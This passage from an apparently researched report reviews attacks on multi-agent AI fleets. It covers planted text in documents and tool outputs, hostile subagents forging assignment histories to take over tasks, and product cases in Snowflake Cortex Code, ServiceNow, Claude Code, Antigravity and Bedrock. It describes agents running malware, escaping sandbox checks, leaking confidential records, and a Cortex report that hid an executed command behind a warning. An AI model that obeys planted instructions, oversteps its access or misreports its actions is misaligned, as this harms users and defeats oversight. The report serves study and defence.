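These numbers don't refute Paul and Nandy, because the two studies defined success differently. In the test by Nöther and colleagues, the planted text had to make the agent that read it pass an order to a second agent, which then had to obey. Paul and Nandy counted a success as soon as the targeted agent overstepped its role. Paul and Nandy also refined their texts, while Nöther and colleagues used one crude formula throughout. Within the study by Nöther and colleagues, results also varied by team. For the personal assistant, which has a central planner much like the dinner fleet's orchestrator, attacks through tool outputs worked almost as often as attacks through user input (52% against 56%). For the software company, the figures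 were 21% and 58%.

Nöther and colleagues conclude that a hostile agent is much more effective than injected text. Their main results support this only because the paper counts an attack as successful if it works from at least one position in the team. Averaged across positions, a hostile agent did worse than text in the user's request and slightly worse than text in a tool's output. (The overall averages in the paper's appendix are a quarter higher than the ones used here, apparently because the paper divides the sum for five teams by four.) The best-position measure fits an attacker who can choose which agent to supply, but the average is more relevant to one who happens to have compromised a particular agent, such as a calendar agent.

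Hostile agents were usually most effective as the orchestrator. In the software company, a hostile chief executive agent, which acts as the orchestrator, manipulated the programmer in 83% of attempts, compared with 6% to 28% for other agents. Nöther and colleagues suggest that agents expect a planner to hand out tasks, whereas a dangerous request from a weather agent looks out of place. Orchestrating agents were also easier to manipulate. In the travel team, hostile colleagues manipulated the planner in 56% to 89% of attempts, but the ticketing agent in only 27% to 36%.

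This is some of the most direct evidence on how rank affects vulnerability, and it suggests that specialists are harder to subvert. But persuading a planner to add a dangerous outing to an itinerary is a different task from persuading a ticketing agent to spend money. The travel team's percentages also seem to come from a small sample of about ten actions per target.

The 44% figure for a hostile agent in the *TAMAS* test needs similar caution, because that agent mostly disrupted the team with contradictory or useless output, whereas the attack through the user's request had to get an agent to call a harmful tool.

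Kavathekar and colleagues found that attacks through tool output succeeded in 27% of attempts under a central orchestrator, 56% when agents took turns in a fixed order, and 52% when each agent chose which went next. They don't explain the difference. The orchestrator may work from its own plan and so be less likely to follow a stray instruction that a subagent brings back. But an orchestrator doesn't always help. In OMNI-LEAK, adding one made data theft easier with one of the models and slightly harder with another.

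### Orders from a fellow agent

Unlike an orchestrator, a subagent takes its orders from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether this matters by delivering the same malicious command to 18 models in three ways. In the first test, the user's prompt contained the command. In the second, the command was hidden in a document that the agent looked up. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and asked a second agent, which had access to a command line, to run the command.

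Of the 18 models tested, 17 ran the malware when the command was in the user's prompt, 15 when it was in a document, and all 18 when another agent asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 recognised the command in the document as malicious and refused it, but ran it when another agent asked.

The researchers counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware once in up to 18 tries, so these totals don't measure how often the attacks succeed. The most effective single prompt for the document attack worked on 78% of the models, while the most effective one for the two-agent attack worked on all of them.

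They conclude that models trust other agents too much. Another possible explanation is the division of labour. The agent that read the document could see the suspicious text around the command but had no command line, so passing the request along may have seemed harmless. The agent with the command line received only the command, without the text that might have made it look suspicious. In the Magentic-One test by Arora and colleagues, a narrow instruction also hid the harmful aim from a subagent.

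A narrow job can also protect a subagent. In a follow-up test of three models, none ran the malware in the two-agent setup when the second agent's only tool tested network connections. The second agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. All three models ran the malware when a single agent with that tool received the attack directly or read it in a document. With a more flexible tool, the two-agent attack worked again on all three.

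### Cheaper models do more of the reading

A subagent often runs on a cheaper model than the orchestrator, which gives attackers an advantage unrelated to the subagent's position below the orchestrator. Wang and Mannby separated the effect of the model from the effect of position in their experiment with forged records by running the same questions with different models as the subagent. The table shows how many of 180 questions ended in the attacker's answer.

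| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Subagent on the same model | Subagent on a cheaper model | Cheaper model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forged annotation | 1 | 0 | 20 | 22 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 0 | 75 | 136 |
| Codex, one forged annotation | 0 | 1 | 44 | 58 |

Running an agent as a subagent did no measurable harm when it used the same model as the orchestrator. When the subagent used a cheaper model, the fleet took on much of that model's weakness, although the orchestrator caught some of the errors. In a simple fleet the researchers built themselves, a GPT-5.5 orchestrator gave the attacker's answer 6 times in 180 when its subagent was also GPT-5.5, and 92 times when its subagent was the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

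This pattern holds only for forgeries that the stronger model would have caught. Codex's orchestrator accepted another kind of forgery on 172 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, so using a weaker subagent could hardly raise that number. The way a report arrives also affects whether models accept it. In a separate test, models accepted a false report 85% of the time when it came as a subagent's result and 46% of the time when the same text came as a message from a fellow agent.

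The Claude Code comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of model age. Its subagent was Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) places in the company's "small, fast model class". The orchestrator was Opus 5, which is larger and newer. The Codex result is easier to interpret because both models belong to the GPT-5.6 generation.

A model's age could matter a lot. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

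In Anthropic's browser tests from May 2026, attacks succeeded less often against larger models, but the models also came from different generations, so size may not explain the difference. Without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reported, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against the larger Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. Safeguards made more difference than the choice of model, cutting the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 falls short of recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment, but that is a much broader measure than resistance to planted text.

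The 2025 studies give mixed evidence on whether smaller models are easier to attack. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, all four smaller open models ran malware from a poisoned document, but only one of the three larger ones did. In the *TAMAS* tests with a central orchestrator, tool-output attacks worked more often on GPT-4o mini than on GPT-4o (16% vs. 8%), but less often on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite than on the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash (4% vs. 14%). With only 50 attempts per model, either difference could be due to chance.

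Nöther and colleagues found that larger models were easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. A hostile agent succeeded in 82% of cases with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and in 68% with the 8-billion version. The hostile agent ran on the same model as its victims, so part of this gap may reflect a more capable attacker. But the larger Llama was also more vulnerable to attacks placed in the user's request (64% against 52%), which involved no hostile agent. Attacks on a small model may sometimes fail simply because the model isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions.

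Wang and Mannby's simulations with 18 models suggest why no single ranking of models by size holds for every attack. A forged document changed the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, the larger of the two Codex models, every time, but changed those of Haiku 4.5 only 26% of the time. When a fellow agent asserted the wrong answer without evidence, the two stronger models never changed their answers, while Haiku 4.5 did 28% of the time. The stronger models followed the evidence they were given, which helps unless the evidence is forged. In the file-search experiment, Opus 5 resisted the forgeries because it could open the genuine record and compare.

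For the dinner fleet, this makes the choice of model for the web reader more important than its place in the hierarchy. People often give routine, high-volume work like reading a dozen restaurant pages to a cheap model, and this work also exposes the model to text written by strangers.

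## Can a subagent gain authority it was never given?

The dinner fleet's web reader is honest unless something it reads misleads it, but a subagent from another company may be hostile from the start. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) treats both cases as one threat. It adds that a hostile agent may persuade an honest one to take the harmful step, so that the honest agent appears in the logs as the culprit.

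*The Show-Up Attack* points out that ordinary companies, not just criminals, have a reason to want the agents they supply involved in more of a user's tasks, since each task brings attention and perhaps a sale.

### Hiring an agent from outside

Suppose the office manager's orchestrator hires a booking agent from one firm and a payment agent from another. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for this, in April 2025. Each outside agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes its skills partly in ordinary language, and the orchestrator's model reads the card when choosing which agent to hire. The protocol does not require the hired agent to reveal its plans, tools or prompts, according to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026). The office manager may therefore have no thread to open, even if she wants to look.

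The card is a supplier's first chance to ask for special treatment. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two annotators rated 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction to make its agent the top recommendation for cryptocurrency tools. The annotators judged only the text, so a card rated benign could still belong to a hostile agent. A supplier can sign its card cryptographically, but the signature proves who published the claims, not that they are true.

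Models can screen the cards automatically, but their accuracy varies. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 honest ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged nearly half the honest cards.

On phones, this arrangement is less advanced than talk of "app agents" suggests. McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, describes Google's plans for Android, where users increasingly ask an AI to do a task instead of opening the app themselves. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* explains how an app can offer an assistant particular functions, such as creating a calendar event. Such a function is a tool, with no model of its own that could try to influence the orchestrator. Ma (2026) reports in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* that ByteDance's Doubao assistant, which went on sale to consumers in September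 2026, carries out tasks across apps through simulated taps and supported tools. Many apps have rejected it, including Alipay, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). A phone on which rival companies' agents compete for the assistant's attention is plausible, but these products are not clear examples of one.

### Being consulted and taking over

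Zhang, Dong and colleagues simulated such a phone in *The Show-Up Attack*. An orchestrator directs nine subagents, each with its own service, such as payments, email, photos or food delivery. The researchers collected 188 everyday tasks, about half of which need only one subagent, and decided which subagents belong in each task.

In the basic test, one subagent is hostile. It receives one legitimate job and, while doing it, can send messages arguing for a bigger role. Two to four ordinary tasks follow, with no further attack. The researchers then check whether the hostile agent takes part in those outside its remit.

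Say the payment agent is hostile and the user next wants to wish Bob good morning. The orchestrator should go straight to the messaging agent. The study counts two grades of success for the attacker:

- **Show-up.** The hostile agent takes part at all. For example, the orchestrator asks the payment agent about the message first, and its advice or approval bears on what happens next.
- **Influential show-up.** The orchestrator hands the payment agent the whole task. The payment agent passes it to the messaging agent, collects the result and reports back, so it now manages a colleague. These cases also count as show-ups.

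With the same model in every role, attacks that used only the hostile agent's own messages produced a show-up in 28% of eligible tasks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 39% for Qwen3.8-Flash, 63% for Kimi K3, 71% for GLM-5.3, 72% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 85% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Nearly all of these were takeovers. Attacks that used other agents or a web page produced show-ups at similar rates (28% to 74%) but fewer takeovers (16% to 53%). Without an attack, the same agents strayed into other agents' tasks 0.3% to 1.6% of the time.

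Changing the model in every role changes both the attacker and its victim, so it can't separate their effects. When Zhang and colleagues kept Qwen3.8-Flash as the attacker and varied the rest of the fleet, attacks using the hostile agent's own messages succeeded between 32% of the time, against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 73%, against GPT-5.6-Sol. When they kept GPT-5.6-Sol as the orchestrator and varied the attacker, success ranged only from 73% to 85%. The victim's model therefore mattered more. GPT-5.6-Sol, the orchestrator that was easiest to sway, is one the paper singles out for its strong abilities as an agent.

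### Why a forged record beats a bare claim

The study tried six kinds of approach. The table gives the share of eligible tasks with a show-up, again with one model in every role.

| What the hostile agent does | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a wider role, without evidence | 83% | 16% | 80% | 52% | 16% | 1% |
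| Forges a history of past assignments | 85% | 99% | 68% | 69% | 63% | 53% |
| Pretends its own task is still running | 85% | 96% | 68% | 68% | 32% | 26% |
| Misleads honest subagents into recommending it | 87% | 97% | 74% | 70% | 43% | 35% |
| Has accomplices refuse work that doesn't come through it | 64% | 19% | 39% | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| Cites a web page that the attacker controls | 66% | 79% | 77% | 70% | 53% | 35% |

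Forged evidence had the largest effect on models that usually rejected bare claims. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted the bare claim 16% of the time, but 99% of the time when it came with an invented history. GPT-5.6-Sol usually accepted the claim without evidence, and GLM-5.3 accepted the bare claim more often than it accepted anything else.

Zhang et al. suggest that invented context or a colleague's support makes an unconvincing claim more believable. The way an orchestrator keeps track of its team may also contribute, because a forged history, unlike a bare claim, presents a change in how work is assigned as existing practice. In this simulation, a summariser wrote notes into the orchestrator's memory after every task, including any "routing updates", so a false entry could have been stored beside genuine ones. The study did not test this explanation.

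Obstruction was much less effective than persuasion. Every model gave in less often when accomplices refused to work except through the hostile agent than when honest subagents recommended that agent.

### Why the user may not notice

The message to Bob usually still goes out, because the hostile agent passes the job to the agent that can do it. When the hostile agent attacked through its own messages, fleets running on Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 97% of their tasks, about as many as without an attack. Someone who reads only the final report would have no reason to suspect an attack.

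Attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol were easier to notice. Its task success fell by 17 percentage points under these attacks, to 81%, and by 26 points when other agents or a web page were part of the attack. A regular user might well notice that many failures without knowing the cause. The logs also contained extra tool calls. Tasks where the attack succeeded needed 4.4 more calls than the same tasks without an attack, compared with 0.6 more when the attack failed. Nobody has yet tested how reliably an alarm based on that difference would work.

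A hostile agent that takes over a task learns what the user wants and can influence how the other agents carry it out. It still can't use their tools, because each subagent has its own fixed list. Reid and colleagues describe a way around such a limit, in which an agent without a permission sets up and launches another agent that has it. This works only where subagents can create subagents. The show-up experiments test only whether the attacker gets to participate, not whether it can then steal or damage anything, so an 85% success rate measures only how often it got to participate.

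### Repetition, memory and two weak defences

An attacker who fails can try again at the next legitimate job. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack up to twelve times, using only bare claims and starting afresh each time. The chance of at least one success on a given task rose from below 20% to about 65% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, and from about 50% to nearly 90% for Kimi K3. If every attempt had an independent 16% chance, twelve attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time rather than about 65%, so some tasks were probably much harder to get into than others.

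Repeated attacks worked better against Gemini 3.6 Flash when the fleet remembered the earlier attempts. In a continuous series of tasks, the success rate against it reached 100% after three attacks. Against Kimi K3, the rate rose from about 20% after one attack to nearly 90% after nine.

Memory can also keep an attack going after the attacker stops. In one run of 100 tasks on Qwen3.8-Flash, the last of nine attacks came at task 63, when the hostile agent was appearing in some 20% to 30% of recent tasks. That rate rose to about 67% near task 80 before declining. Every five tasks, the system had been copying selected facts from its summaries, including the attacker's claims, into a part of memory that the agents always see. The height of the peak means little because this is a single illustrative run, measured over a moving window of 15 tasks. The delay is more informative, since it would mislead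 anyone who looked for the cause in messages sent around the time of the peak.

The researchers tried two defences on GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. One was an instruction telling the orchestrator not to trust other agents' claims about their authority unless the user or trusted system information confirmed them. This cut the success rate of bare claims against GPT-5.6-Sol from 83% to 26%, and of the web page against Gemini 3.6 Flash from 79% to 16%. It did little against the pretence that a task was still running, perhaps because that involves no open claim to authority. The web page worked somewhat better against GPT-5.6-Sol with the instruction than without it, possibly because the instruction prompted the orchestrator to look for confirmation and the attacker's page supplied it.

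The other defence stopped subagents from giving one another work. Takeovers through misled colleagues fell to zero, as expected, since the hostile agent could no longer delegate. But that agent still appeared in more than 85% of tasks on both models, because the orchestrator kept asking for its opinion. Giving models more time to reason did not help consistently either, and it made Qwen3.8-Flash more vulnerable to the unfinished-task story. None of these measures checks an agent's authority outside the model, as enforced permissions would.

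The scoring is somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the six models under test, judged which cases counted as show-ups, and the paper reports no human check of its verdicts. A program first picked out the tasks in which the hostile agent was in the chain of delegation or answered the orchestrator before the work went out, which left the judge less room for error. The low rate in runs without an attack is only partly reassuring, because the judge read the attack messages in the other runs and they could have biased its verdicts. Judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 1% and 85%, but they could affect which replies counted as useful advice and which as empty.

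The larger limitation is that every test begins with a hostile agent already on the team, so the results show how far such an agent could get in one simulated fleet, but not how often real fleets admit one.

### Authority from a label

A subagent may also gain authority without asking for it. Mao and colleagues varied the label displayed by each of four subagents in the benchmark that produced the 72.0% figure for orchestrators that acted on a contradicted response. A label could give the subagent's model, its price tier, or whether it shared the orchestrator's model family, and some labels were false. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so the subagent it chose would make any changes.

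Orchestrators obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on the fleet's actions, raising the share of tasks in which the harmful response determined what the fleet did from 18.1% to 25.3%.

Some of this jump may come from the models behind the labels rather than the labels themselves. Each combination of label, harmful goal and consultation rule seems to use only one line-up of models, and in the paper's paired examples the line-up changes along with the label.

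The 72.0% figure also leaves out many runs, because 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence when orchestrators could choose whom to consult. When such evidence did arrive, harm spread less often if the orchestrator corrected course early. With all four subagents consulted, harm spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came afterwards.

Mao and colleagues then tested remedies with one orchestrator model, MiniMax-M3, in three harnesses (the software that runs the agents and carries their messages). Hiding the labels was the most consistent remedy in the study, improving 20 of 24 measurements. But the score for harm in the final state of the files fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two. Proving that the labels were genuine raised that harm score in all three, by between 0.2 and 6.5 points out of 100. The researchers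 think this happened because proof makes the label more persuasive.

A model judged these runs too, but here the researchers compared its judgments with those of human experts. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with the experts in 92.7% of 96 runs on whether a contradicted subagent kept control.

### An answer that nobody checked

An attacker needs none of this effort if the orchestrator accepts whatever one subagent returns. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, report this weakness in 78 of 147 recorded agent runs (53.1%), none of which contained an attack. The researchers started from 836 errors that human annotators had already marked in these runs. They kept the kinds of error that an attacker could provoke, that recurred at the same point in several runs, and that spread beyond the agent where they began. They classified 110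 errors as unchecked answers.

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) made the recordings for *TRAIL* by running agents on two benchmarks. No customer was using these agents, although Bappy and colleagues call the recordings "production traces". *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) attributes 117 of the 148 original runs to a manager agent with one search agent. The other 31 come from a coding agent with no subagents, which Deshpande and colleagues had given extra constraints to bring out errors. A fifth of the sample therefore had no subagent's answer to accept, and in the rest the manager had no second subagent to check the answer against.

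The paper's example for this category doesn't fit it either. The orchestrator planned four research steps, carried out none of them and gave an answer that it attributed to knowledge of the literature. It ignored its subagent, which is nearly the opposite of trusting one too readily. The 53.1% therefore covers loosely related mistakes in test runs and is a poor guide to how often orchestrators accept a subagent's claims without checking them.

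Bappy and colleagues also staged attacks of this type in a simulated ten-agent fleet, where they succeeded 79% to 83% of the time on three models. A single bad answer was not enough for these attacks, which faked both the plan and the verdicts of the agents meant to review it. The researchers conclude from the similar rates that a fleet's structure makes it vulnerable and that the choice of model makes only a marginal difference. The show-up results make that hard to accept as a general rule, since the same attacker in the same simulated phone succeeded 32% of the time against one model and 73% against another.

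## What has gone wrong in products people use?

Researchers built most of the fleets in these experiments themselves, but security firms have also found subagent failures in commercial products, including Snowflake's coding agent, ServiceNow's help-desk agents and Claude Code. These firms have a reason to stress the danger because they sell protection against it. PromptArmor monitors its customers' AI suppliers for new risks, and AppOmni used its article to promote a product that monitors agents. However, Snowflake's and Anthropic's own documents confirm the central facts in two of the cases.

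### Snowflake: a warning after the command had run

Cortex Code is a command-line coding agent, like Claude Code, from the data company Snowflake. It can also query the user's Snowflake databases. Snowflake released it on 2 February 2026, and three days later PromptArmor reported that a stranger could use it to run programs on a user's computer.

The attack in PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* starts when a user asks Cortex for help with some open-source code found online:

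1. The main agent sends a subagent to explore the code. The subagent opens the project's introductory file, which has hostile instructions at the bottom.
2. The instructions convince the agent that it must run a command, which downloads a program from the attacker's server and starts it.
3. Cortex should ask the user first. Its checker splits each command into parts and compares them with a list of safe ones, but it ignored anything inside one kind of nested expression. The dangerous part was in such an expression, so no approval prompt appeared.
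4. The agent also requests to run the command outside the sandbox. This would normally need the user's approval too, but the faulty check let it through.
5. The attacker's program finds the login tokens that Cortex has stored and uses them to enter the user's Snowflake account. In the demonstration, it copied all the tables and then deleted them.

The attack worked in about half of PromptArmor's attempts, though the firm does not say how many it made. Users who had not turned on the sandbox were vulnerable too.

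In one run, Cortex used several subagents. The first started another, which ran the harmful command. Its account of what had happened passed to the first subagent and then to the main agent. By the time the account reached the user, it had become a warning not to run a malicious command that Cortex had found. The main agent did not mention that the command had already run.

The faulty check caused the damage, and the lost report only hid it. The check applied to commands from any agent, so Cortex would probably have been open to the same attack without subagents. If Snowflake had fixed only the reporting, the attacker would still have got in, but the user would have known to cancel the stolen tokens, which a user has no reason to do after hearing that Cortex spotted the danger in time.

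Snowflake confirmed the flaw on 12 February and released a fix on 28 February, 23 days after PromptArmor reported it. The fix installs automatically when the user next starts the program. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 16 March. On 16 April, Snowflake added it to the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2026-6442, with a severity of 8.3 out of 10. That entry, Snowflake's *Improper Command Detection Logic Allows RCE in Cortex Code Command-Line Interface* (2026), attributes the flaw to the command check and notes that the attack's success depends on the model. It does not mention subagents or the misleading report, so it does not show whether Snowflake changed how Cortex's agents report to one another.

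No victim is known. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none", but only eleven minutes after Snowflake published the entry, which left little time to investigate. The timing of the repair is somewhat better evidence that nobody exploited the flaw, since it came less than four weeks after the product's release.

Snowflake (2026) announced in September that PromptArmor would test some of its unreleased features, and that the first tests would include a new sandbox for Cortex Code. PromptArmor's future findings about Snowflake will therefore be less independent than this one.

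### ServiceNow: one agent recruits another

ServiceNow's software handles IT requests and other internal work for large organisations, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. In November 2025, AppOmni showed that a user with very few access rights could get these agents to fetch confidential records.

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can call on one another even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. Two background components orchestrate them, one by assigning tasks and the other by finding the agent best suited to each. The components can bring in an agent if the underlying model supports the feature, the agents are on the same team, and the new agent is set as "discoverable". All three conditions are met by default. ServiceNow automatically groups agents into a team when a customer deploys them to the same chat channel.

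Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to file a ticket with hostile instructions in its description. An administrator then set a harmless agent to work on the ticket. The agent normally read and categorised tickets, but the planted instructions were to copy a confidential ticket into the one it was reading. It lacked the means to do this, so the system brought in a record-management agent, which did the copying. The low-privileged user could then read the confidential text by opening their own ticket.

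Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of whoever started the task. In this case an administrator had started it, so every access check correctly allowed the copying. Naik and colleagues later measured the success rate of a similar attack in the laboratory, but AppOmni gives no success rate, so its demonstration shows only that the attack is possible in a commercial product. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user an administrator's role and, where email was available, to send records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

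The administrator had asked for routine work on one ticket and might have seen nothing else. AppOmni says most users and even administrators don't know that the two coordinating components exist. The Hacker News reports that the agents act without the victim organisation's knowledge.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. It has a reasonable argument, because the attack works only if the agents' tools can act without a person's approval, and customers control that setting. An administrator who had to approve each step would have seen a strange request to copy one ticket into another. But ServiceNow chose the defaults that let the agents find each other, and a customer could switch on a ticket sorter without realising that it could use an agent that can change records. The new documentation helps only the administrators who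 read it and change their settings.

The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, classes AppOmni's finding as "risk research, not an incident report", and no victim is known. In October 2025, ServiceNow did patch a different flaw that AppOmni had found in the same product. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of anyone exploiting that flaw before the patch.

### Claude Code: a restriction that did not exist

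PromptArmor's disclosure about Claude Code concerns permissions and describes no attack. It involves dynamic workflows, which Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* presents as a way to run dozens or hundreds of subagents on one job. Claude writes a script that starts the subagents, up to 16 at a time by default and 1,000 in total. The script also determines what happens next and stores the intermediate results, so Claude receives only the final answer.

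How much a Claude Code session may do without asking depends on its permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six, of which four matter here:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only |
| Accept edits | Reading, changing files and common file commands |
| Auto | Everything, subject to an automated safety check |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no such check |

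In an earlier version of the workflow page, Anthropic stated that a workflow's subagents "always run in acceptEdits mode", whatever mode the user had chosen for the session. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reported in June 2026 that in version 2.1.168, then the latest, the subagents instead inherited the session's mode, which could be auto or bypass.

A company might have allowed workflows because it believed that hundreds of unattended subagents could do little more than edit project files. But if a developer ran the session in bypass mode, those subagents could also run arbitrary commands, use the network and change files elsewhere on the computer. The developer had already given the main agent the same freedom, so the mismatch mattered most to people who expected to watch the main agent more closely than its subagents, or who trusted it more. If the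 subagents also inherited manual mode, they would have been more restricted than Anthropic promised, but PromptArmor does not report testing that.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Its workflow page no longer promises this restriction and instead refers readers to Anthropic's general rules for subagents. Under those rules, a subagent runs in the same mode as the main conversation whenever that mode is accept edits, auto or bypass. The documentation now matches what PromptArmor found.

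The same rules prevent a developer from putting one subagent in a stricter mode. If the main conversation is in auto mode, for example, Claude Code ignores a subagent's manual setting. The developer can still limit the subagent by removing some of its tools. If a user approves a background subagent's request for the rest of the session, the approval also covers the main agent.

Users may see little of a workflow, even when the job is large. In manual and accept-edits modes, Claude Code shows the planned phases and asks for approval before each run, unless the user has told it to stop asking about that workflow. In auto mode, now the default for many users, it asks only before the first workflow the user ever launches. It doesn't ask at all in bypass mode, or in auto mode with the ultracode setting on. During a run, the user can open any subagent to read its instructions, recent tool calls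 and results, but few people will do this for hundreds of subagents.

PromptArmor's *What is the risk of Claude Dynamic Workflows?* suggests that planted text could persuade Claude to write and launch a malicious workflow, though PromptArmor does not demonstrate such an attack. The subagents and the automated check on their actions would probably never see the planted text. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the check in auto mode does not treat the workflow script's instructions to a subagent as a request from the user, which addresses part of the problem. Anthropic has also closed a more direct route. Before Claude Code version 2.1.210, a keyword that starts a workflow worked even in someone else's comment on a code change, if Claude Code had relayed the comment into the conversation. The keyword now works only in prompts that the user types.

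### Antigravity and Bedrock: attacks from the top down

The Snowflake attack began when a subagent read hostile text, but in a similar attack on Antigravity, Google's code editor, the main agent read it first. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, which Willison (2025) shared on 25 November 2025, describes a user who gives the main agent a link to a programming guide containing instructions in type too small for a person to notice. The main agent follows them and gathers passwords and pieces of code from the user's project. Antigravity's settings bar it from reading the password file directly, but it gets the contents through the command line. It then puts the data into a web address and has a browser subagent open it, which sends the data to the attacker.

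The browser subagent opened the page that the main agent had chosen. Antigravity limits the browser to a list of sites, but the default list included one where anyone can record incoming visits. Data theft in Antigravity did not require the subagent, since PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out without the browser.

PromptArmor thinks a user would be unlikely to notice what the main agent was doing and stop it, because Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for a review. Google warns users about data theft when they first open Antigravity. PromptArmor took this to mean that Google already knew of the risk, so it published its findings without reporting them to Google first. According to another researcher's account in AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025),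 Google called a separate Antigravity finding a known issue and expected behaviour, outside the scope of its programme for reporting flaws.

Amazon's Bedrock service lets companies build their own fleets. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes an attack by researchers at Unit 42, part of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, on a demonstration fleet that advised on energy use and consisted of an orchestrator and three subagents. The researchers attacked through the fleet's chat window as ordinary users, so this was direct prompt injection.

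The researchers first worked out how the fleet handled requests. In one of Bedrock's two modes, every request goes through the orchestrator. In the other, a router sends simple requests straight to a subagent, whose answer goes back to the user without passing through the orchestrator. The researchers then got the orchestrator to describe its subagents in general terms, although it had been instructed not to reveal them. With that information, they could write messages that would reach a chosen subagent unchanged in either mode.

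Researchers at Unit 42 got subagents to describe their instructions and tools, and got one to file a fraudulent refund ticket, though it was supposed to file tickets only for solar panel faults it could not resolve. They found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and had left its protections off for the test. When they turned on Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks, it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. The test shows that an outsider can reach a subagent through the orchestrator, but it gives little evidence about fleets that use the filter.

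### How the cases compare

| Product | Where the hostile text arrived | What the subagent did | What the person saw | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Cortex Code | A subagent | Ran the attacker's program | In one run, a warning not to run it | Repaired the command check |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | A ticket-sorting agent | Copied a confidential ticket, after another agent's task led to its recruitment | Possibly only the routine result | Called it intended and changed the documentation |
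| Claude Code workflows | No attack | Ran in the session's mode, not the promised one | Documentation that was wrong | No public reply; the documentation now matches |
| Google Antigravity | The main agent | Opened a web address containing stolen data | The theft in progress, if watching | Warns users of the risk |
| Amazon Bedrock demonstration | The chat window | Filed a fraudulent ticket | The user was the attacker | Confirmed that its protections block the attack |

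None of these disclosures identifies a victim. They come from researchers who chose which products to examine, so they can't show how often attacks enter through subagents or whether criminals prefer that route.

Each of the four attacks relied on both a misled agent and a gap in the controls around it: a faulty command check in Snowflake, tools that could act without approval in ServiceNow, a risky site on Antigravity's default list, or a missing filter in Unit 42's test. Closing these gaps doesn't require making the model harder to fool, and Snowflake repaired its gap without doing so.

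Snowflake treated its problem as a flaw and updated customers' software automatically. ServiceNow and Google treated theirs as known consequences of how their products work, which leaves much of the protection to customers and how they configure the products.

### What gets lost on the way up

The misleading Snowflake warning is the clearest product example of a report that hides an attack from the person in charge. However, it came from a single run, and PromptArmor does not say at which handoff the missing fact was dropped.

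In Wang and Mannby's experiment, an orchestrator could find a clue missing from a report by opening the forged document itself. Cortex's main agent needed a record of the subagent's actions to learn whether the command had run, because it could not find that out by rereading the hostile file. The log of Cortex's commands was such a record and included the request to leave the sandbox, but a user who trusted the warning had little reason to check it.

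Ordinary faults can leave a subagent's actions unreported in the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a subagent in a Claude Code workflow stops producing output for too long, it restarts with the same instructions but no record of its first attempt. The progress view marks the retry, but any files the first attempt changed stay changed. An example script in the same documentation discards the empty results from failed subagents. If a planted instruction had misled one of them before it failed, the final report could omit that subagent while its changes remained in the project.

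The evidence can also be easy to miss. When a background subagent outside a workflow finishes successfully, it normally stays in Claude Code's task list for 30 seconds. Anthropic says users of recent versions can reopen some subagents' transcripts after that. However, users must first suspect that something is wrong.

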